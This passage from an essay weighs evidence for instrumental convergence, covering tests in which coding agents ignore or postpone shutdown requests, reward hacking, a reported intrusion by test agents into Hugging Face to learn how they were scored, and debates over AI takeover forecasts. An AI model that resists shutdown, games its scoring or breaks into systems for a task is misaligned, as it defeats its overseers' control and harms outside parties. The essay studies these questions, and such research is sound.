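Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that agents gave. In the tests with a signature check, agents cited unfinished work in 26 to 34 per cent of the failures, saying either that the task came first or that it was nearly done. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. This is the motive the convergence argument describes, but it appeared in at most about 1 per cent of all the tests. On Terminal-Bench, agents cited suspicion of the request more often than unfinished work, and on SWE-bench they gave no reason in just over half of the failures. On SWE-chat, nearly a fifth of the failures came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake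 than resistance.

One of the six requests said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes, which left little reason to finish. Agents ignored this request least often in all three settings. On SWE-chat, they ignored it 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain instruction to stop. This is what we would expect if agents carry on for the sake of the task. But the six requests differ in wording as well as in what they imply. Agents ignored an emergency halt from a human overseer only 0.4 per cent of the time on SWE-chat, even though it left the task as useful as ever.

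The timing of the request had a less consistent effect. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent when the request came near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent when it came near the end, and claims to be nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked around the middle and then fell. Qwen's failure rate there dropped from 21.6 per cent at the start to 2.9 per cent at the end, mostly because it treated the request as suspicious less often.

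These tests only measure what an agent does once a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The agents' goals all came from the tasks they were given, so the results can't show how an agent would behave if training had given it a goal of its own. The models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Two AI judges rated the programming benchmarks as very likely to be evaluations, although their ratings of the developers' conversations were less certain.

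Mia Hopman and colleagues (March 2026) looked for scheming in realistic scenarios that offered agents a chance to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that the base rates were also low, but highly sensitive to prompt snippets that encouraged agency. Hopman's team counted only the covert pursuit of goals that nobody had assigned, so we can't compare their rates directly with those for shortcuts or stop requests.

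### Habits, stories and scores

Under most of the rival explanations, the agent did resist shutdown or take a resource, but not because it had worked out that doing so would help with its task.

AI models that resist shutdown may be imitating people. In a University of California study, models acted to keep other models from being shut down, which the researchers called peer preservation. They suggested that the models could be following patterns in human writing, where people protect those they care about and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). The researchers also mention "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Saving another model has no obvious benefit for the task, so usefulness is not the most natural explanation. If models have learned a reluctance to see others shut down, they could have learned to resist their own shutdown in the same way.

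Training may also produce a habit of getting past obstacles. Palisade Research thinks that current methods tend to produce models that "go hard" at their tasks. In another of its experiments, OpenAI's o1 faced a strong chess program and tried to win by tampering with the game. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing. Over many tasks, the model could learn to get past whatever is in the way, whether a software error or a message about shutdown, without needing to think about the value of survival.

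*Instrumental Choices* can't rule out such a habit, because a useless shortcut removes no obstacle, and a model that had merely learned to clear obstacles would ignore it too. Planning, in Ngo and colleagues' sense, depends on predicting outcomes. To distinguish it from habit, researchers would need an unfamiliar situation in which the usual way past an obstacle makes the outcome worse. The chimpanzees that kept avoiding a harmless trap failed a test of this kind.

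A third possibility is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. One commenter on the shutdown experiments suggested that models trained on problems with checkable answers behave as if a hidden grader were always about to mark them. On this account, they finish the maths because doing so earned marks in training. If so, a model told in the prompt that it gets full marks for accepting a shutdown should stop resisting, even with half the problems unsolved.

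Reward hacking and instrumental reasoning can occur together, although they are often presented as alternatives, because what a system pursues is separate from how it chooses its actions. For example, a system pursuing a high score has an instrumental reason to avoid being switched off before it is graded. Reward hacking competes with the convergence argument only when it consists of habits that training happened to reward. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their benchmark can't identify whether a model represents or exploits a learned reward function.

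### Would other goals lead to the same means?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different final goals, so the most relevant experiment would vary the goal and check whether agents still chose the same means. None of the studies described here does this.

*Instrumental Choices* uses seven tasks, but each has its own shortcut, so the task and the means change together. Similar means also had very different results. Moving credit between teams was one of three tasks that together produced 73 of the 86 cases, while using a more privileged account was one of the four that produced the other 13. The ShutdownMod tests examine the same means, continuing after a request to stop, across 150 tasks and conversations. But these all involve software, and they may not involve different final goals. An assistant that wants only to do what users ask would have the same final goal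 in every one.

Some people doubt that this distinction matters. One commenter on Palisade's results argued that an AI that took up a new goal in every session would be about as dangerous as one with a single lasting goal, because it could work out each time that survival and resources would help. The reply was that if people can set the goal for each session in plain language, they can also set limits that take priority over it. On that view, the worrying case is a goal that comes from training and that instructions don't override. The disagreement is partly about how reliably such limits would hold, which short tests with current models can't settle.

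InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of 76 written scenarios in six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and deception. Another AI model judges whether each response shows instrumental behaviour. The scenarios differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the overall score whether there was convergence, with different goals leading to the same means. Later studies have used the benchmark to measure how training and prompts change the score.

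*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen points in its later training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, it gave instrumental responses in 19 of 76 scenarios. The number rose to 29 after training on preferences between answers and to 35 early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 9 by the end of that stage. The drop from 19 to 9 is statistically significant, although the paper's abstract and results section give different p-values. The absolute numbers are less certain, because two judge models agreed on only 55 per cent of the responses at the peak and 88 per cent at the end.

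The scenarios stayed the same throughout, so avoiding shutdown was equally useful in every test, but training changed how often the model recommended it. At first, reinforcement learning made this model more inclined to pursue instrumental goals, as one might expect from a method that rewards success, but the effect did not last.

Prompts can have an even larger effect. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short text to the end of each scenario. One version told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental responses 81.69 per cent of the time with the first text and 2.82 per cent with the second. The first text more or less asks for instrumental behaviour, so the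 high score may mean that the model was following instructions rather than reasoning about what would help its task. Hoscilowicz treats the scores only as labels for the model's outputs and makes no claim about what happens inside it.

The missing experiment would independently vary the agent's goal and whether taking resources helps achieve it. Suppose researchers gave copies of the institute's computing agent ten very different goals, such as finishing jobs, checking old results for errors, or using as little electricity as possible. Each copy would have the same chance to take two idle machines, but the machines would help with its goal in only half the runs. For the agent that saves electricity, for example, the machines might be more efficient than its own in some runs and less efficient in others. The rules about permission would be equally clear in every run.

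If agents take the machines because the machines are useful, they should take them more often when the machines help, whatever the goal. An agent that gathers machines out of habit would take them in both halves of the experiment. An agent that imitates stories about power-hungry computers might take machines but ignore an equally useful resource that appears in no story, so the researchers should include a useful resource they have invented. They should also repeat the experiment with goals instilled through training, because an agent may treat a goal in a prompt as just another instruction. A positive result would support the claim that agents take resources because they are useful, across a range of goals. It would not show that those goals resemble the ones real systems have, or that agents would take more than two machines.

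### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

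In the same month, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

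The agents most likely broke in to learn how the test was scored so that they could do better on it, since understanding a scoring system is unlikely to be a goal in itself. That would make the break-in an instrumental act with a real victim. It also looks like reward hacking, because the agents were paying attention to how they would be scored. The two explanations are compatible, since a high score would be the goal and the attack a means to it. The case would then resemble Russell's coffee robot, where the harm comes from pursuing a goal without malice.

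The incident is weaker evidence of convergence. All the agents were taking the same test, so they probably had much the same goal, and the scoring rules they sought were useful specifically for that test. Those rules would not help someone make paperclips or cure a disease. By METR's account, the agents were not trying to survive or to build up resources for later.

The 700 agents that joined the attack are weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions that attacking would be useful, because the agents were in contact with each other and some may have gone along with what others had started. About 500 other agents in the same test did not join, although they presumably had as much to gain.

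An investigation after the event can establish what agents did and what they wrote about it, but not what they would have done under different incentives. Researchers could try to find out by running a sealed copy of the test in which they explain the scoring rules to some agents at the start and withhold them from others. If only the agents who weren't told the rules went looking for them elsewhere, the better explanation would be that they did so because the rules would help with their task. If both groups went looking, the cause would more likely be habit or the influence of other agents.

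## Can a catastrophe be predicted without describing how it happens?

Researchers can't rerun a catastrophe under different incentives, as they can a small act of rule-breaking. Some people who predict a catastrophe say they can foresee the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that AIs much smarter than people would develop goals of their own, come into conflict with humanity and win easily. Part of the book is a story about an AI named Sable. In an online supplement, *One Extinction Scenario*, they explain that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may be plausible, but after a few such choices any particular course of events becomes very unlikely. They still think the outcome is predictable, because "many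 paths lead to the same destination".

In his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses chess to illustrate how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves, because he can only guess the move that he himself thinks is best. If Kasparov played a weaker grandmaster, Yudkowsky's guess for any given position would be the same whichever player was moving. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict the moves, only the likely winner.

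In a later discussion of the essay, a reader objected that outcomes can be predictable in this way even when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads in 1,000 tosses is over 99 per cent.

Both predictions are sound, but for different reasons. The coin prediction follows from a mathematical proof about independent tosses. The chess prediction depends on several facts. Everyone knows the rules, so neither player can surprise the other with a move outside them. Everyone also knows that each player wants to checkmate the other. And chess organisations use a long record of games to calculate ratings that predict results. By one estimate, the program Stockfish 14 is rated about 3,550, while Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, has been rated about 2,850. Under the standard formula, Stockfish should score about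 98 points to Carlsen's 2 over a hundred games.

### What carries over from chess

Unlike chess, a conflict between people and AI would have no list of legal moves. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this favours the AI, which might find moves that people don't know are possible, but it also makes the result less certain. A commenter in a discussion of chess and real conflicts argued that the world is so unpredictable that greater intelligence may help only on average, over a very long time, and not in a single struggle for control. The commenter's example was that even someone much smarter than a meteorologist would struggle to make a better forecast of the weather a year ahead. How much this matters depends on how many attempts the AI gets. An AI that could fail without being noticed and try again would benefit from its average advantage, but one whose operators would switch it off after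 the first failure might not.

The ratings also assume that both players start with the same pieces. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games that the blogger titotal, an amateur player, played against a chess program that started without some of its pieces. He won easily when the program had no queen. When it had no bishops, he won two of the first four games. When it was missing only a rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one. Whether a head start can overcome a huge difference in skill therefore depends on how big the head start is.

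*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero reliably beats grandmasters in a fair game. But its estimated rating is about 3,500 and a pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, so starting three or four pawns down would cancel its advantage over a player rated 2,800.

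If people and AI came into conflict, people would begin with control of the power stations, factories and weapons. Nobody knows how large an advantage this would give them. It would be smaller if they had already put AI in charge of much of the economy.

An AI could win a conflict with humans without being good at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a drawn position that the chess engine Stockfish evaluated as winning because it had extra pieces. Stockfish still beats every human despite weaknesses like this. So an AI's mistakes in some tasks don't show that people would be safe in a conflict with it.

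The most important difference is that the rules of chess make the players opponents. The comparison applies to AI only if the AI and humanity would be opponents too. Instrumental convergence is supposed to establish this, but the institute's computing agent might be better than the technicians at any kind of planning and still have no reason to compete with them, if its only goal is to finish its job on time.

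There is also no record of such conflicts. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and treats as unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

### Checking the forecast before the end

Critics object that nobody can check a forecast of extinction until it is too late. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation.

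The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which they think more observation would do little to resolve.

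Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous system would get far enough to do great harm. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its operators would shut it down and redesign it. An organisation would give a system control over something important only after it had behaved well in less important jobs. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but the two regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

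This is a causal account of how people would prevent a catastrophe, and parts of it can be tested. The intrusion into Hugging Face exposes one weakness, because OpenAI's agents did real damage during a test, before anyone had given them an important job. But OpenAI then acted to contain them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argued that the category of speculative risk is incoherent, because forecasters have the same kind of uncertainty about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. The group added that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they knew they were safe. In early March 2020, for example, some people dismissed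 the risk of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

COVID is a good example of why one should prepare for a danger without waiting for proof. But the people who predicted a pandemic knew how a virus passes from one person to the next and could measure how fast it was spreading in Wuhan, so the example doesn't show that a forecast can be made without this kind of knowledge.

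In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable in practice because it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They don't ask for evidence from an existing superintelligence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models behave in a friendly way, then claimed that their theory had always allowed for it.

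One defender of such forecasts argued that whether a prediction is testable depends on which rival prediction it is compared with. If some people expect a fire to kill a dog, they disagree about the fire itself with anyone who expects it to go out. But they disagree with someone who expects it to burn hotter and spare the dog only about whether the dog survives. Similarly, people who feared AI made testable predictions when they disagreed with those who thought it would never act as an agent, but they disagree about much less with optimists who also expect powerful agents. A critic replied that a theory compatible with every observation is still less testable than one that rules some out. Even if the defender is right, when two views predict the same events until the very end, the events so far can't show that one of them is almost certainly true.

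Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems. Barnett and colleagues report six examples from the book's online appendix, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail and another model's cheating on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say these examples fit better with the theory that AIs have alien drives than with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are typically human. They may be right, but an AI with human vices and much more power could still be dangerous.

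Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as evidence for their view but friendly behaviour as only weak evidence against it, because companies train models to appear friendly. This can be reasonable. Suppose an AI with safe goals behaves well in 99 per cent of tests and one with dangerous goals does so in 95 per cent. A bad result is then five times as likely to come from the dangerous AI as from the safe one, while a good result is about equally likely from either.

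With the same figures, however, a hundred independent good results in a row would favour safe goals by about 62 to 1. To reject this conclusion, a defender of the theory would have to argue that the results are not independent, because an AI that understood it was being tested could behave well every time. That is possible, but then no amount of good behaviour in tests could count against the theory. Researchers would need other evidence, such as a reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings.

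Yudkowsky and Soares have a further reason to discount tests on present systems. They say engineers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range of capability between the two. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. The two sides therefore disagree about the path. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't need to know it, but their forecast requires that AI systems become too strong to correct before people learn enough from weaker ones.

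### Two attempts to describe the path

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI agents to speed up its research. One of these systems, Agent-4, comes to care more about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI than about the rules its developers tried to teach it. It starts to design a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

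The scenario has two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears losing its lead to China. Its AI systems gain the government's trust, build up a robot economy and, in 2030, kill nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. In the other, the company slows down and replaces Agent-4 with systems it can monitor better, and humanity survives. The AI Futures Project says the scenario depends mainly on how AI companies, the government and the military adopt AI.

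Instrumental convergence explains why Agent-4 has reason to hide its plans and protect its goals, and why its successor has reason to gather resources and remove threats. It doesn't explain why AI research speeds up so much, why the government trusts the systems or how the weapons work. It also doesn't explain why the two versions end differently, since Agent-4 has the same instrumental reasons in both and the difference comes from what the committee does.

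RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, started with human extinction and worked backwards to how an AI could cause it. Its study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examined three routes: nuclear war, engineered diseases and malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to do harm. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers found that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause but not impossible. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes and pandemics a bigger threat.

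Killing everyone would be difficult partly because there are so many people living in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, so an AI would probably have to find and kill the survivors.

The study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would need the objective of doing so. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep running without anyone to maintain it. The Sociable, a news site, similarly reports that AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

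Instrumental convergence could help explain why an AI would seek control of physical systems, deceive people and learn to run without them. It doesn't give an AI the goal of causing extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it does. They expect an AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. To cause extinction, that side effect would have to kill even small, scattered groups of survivors, for example because the AI used up the land or made the climate unliveable. RAND's work doesn't rule this out, but it gives an idea of how much anyone predicting extinction would have to explain.

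An AI's self-preservation may protect people for a while. If it depends on human workers for electricity and repairs, it has an instrumental reason to keep them alive until it can replace them.

RAND's conclusions also apply only to extinction, not to other catastrophes. Its researchers judged that a single nuclear winter would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, but it could still kill an enormous number of people.

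### Why a more detailed story is less probable

Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. With ten such steps, it falls to about 11 per cent.

Specific details make a scenario easier to test. In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department doesn't sign major contracts with the leading AI companies until late 2026, but it actually signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them in the summer of 2025. That mistake hardly matters to the plot. But if 2027 ends and no AI has greatly accelerated AI research, the scenario will have failed at a step that the rest of the plot depends on. That outcome wouldn't refute the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone built it, because that claim includes no date and no events that must happen first.

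A catastrophe can be more likely than any one account of how it would happen, since there may be many ways it could happen. Suppose an AI tried 20 independent plans to disempower humanity, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. Each plan would probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 88 per cent. This supports the claim that an outcome can be easier to predict than how it will come about.

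However, all 20 plans require an AI that wants to disempower humanity. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that such an AI exists, the probability of a catastrophe is about 9 per cent, and no number of extra plans could raise it above 10 per cent. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why an AI would have that motive, and if it doesn't, having many possible plans can't make up for it. The plans may also not be independent. If people discovered the first one and switched the AI off, it couldn't try the other 19.

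Some researchers expect people to lose their influence gradually as companies and governments replace them with AI, without any AI setting out to take power. If this happened, people who had predicted disempowerment from instrumental convergence would have been right about the outcome but wrong about the cause.

### A path, a direction or an unknown danger

Someone who knows the path to an outcome can say what happens at each stage, as biologists can for a nerve signal. It is also possible to know only the direction, which means having good reason to expect the outcome without being able to name the stages. For example, an observer can expect the stronger of two unequal chess players to win without being able to predict the moves. Someone who appeals to unknown unknowns claims less than either, only that something nobody has thought of might happen.

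Yudkowsky and Soares think they know the direction. That can be enough to predict the result if the missing details would not change it, as with the cracked flask. Bensinger's claim about successful plans has the same form.

Barnett and colleagues deny that Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to predict catastrophe without describing how it happens, and think the pair's theory only explains events after they happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument rests on assumptions about how people will build and use AI, which research could show to be false, so they treat it as a claim about a path that may not exist. The RAND study examined three paths and found them very hard to complete.

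The AI Futures Project describes a possible path to catastrophe in *AI 2027*, but it also cites the writer Nassim Taleb's warning about "black swans", events that don't fit anyone's models, and says that policymakers shouldn't ignore them. The possibility of such events is a good reason to keep emergency plans and spare capacity, but not to expect a catastrophe, because surprises can also be good. Engineers might find an unexpectedly easy way to make AI safe, or an AI's plan might fail for a reason that neither it nor anyone else foresaw.

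The case that we can predict the direction of events without knowing the steps is strongest for an AI that has near-absolute power and goals incompatible with human survival. It is much weaker for an AI that still depends on people and has limited goals.
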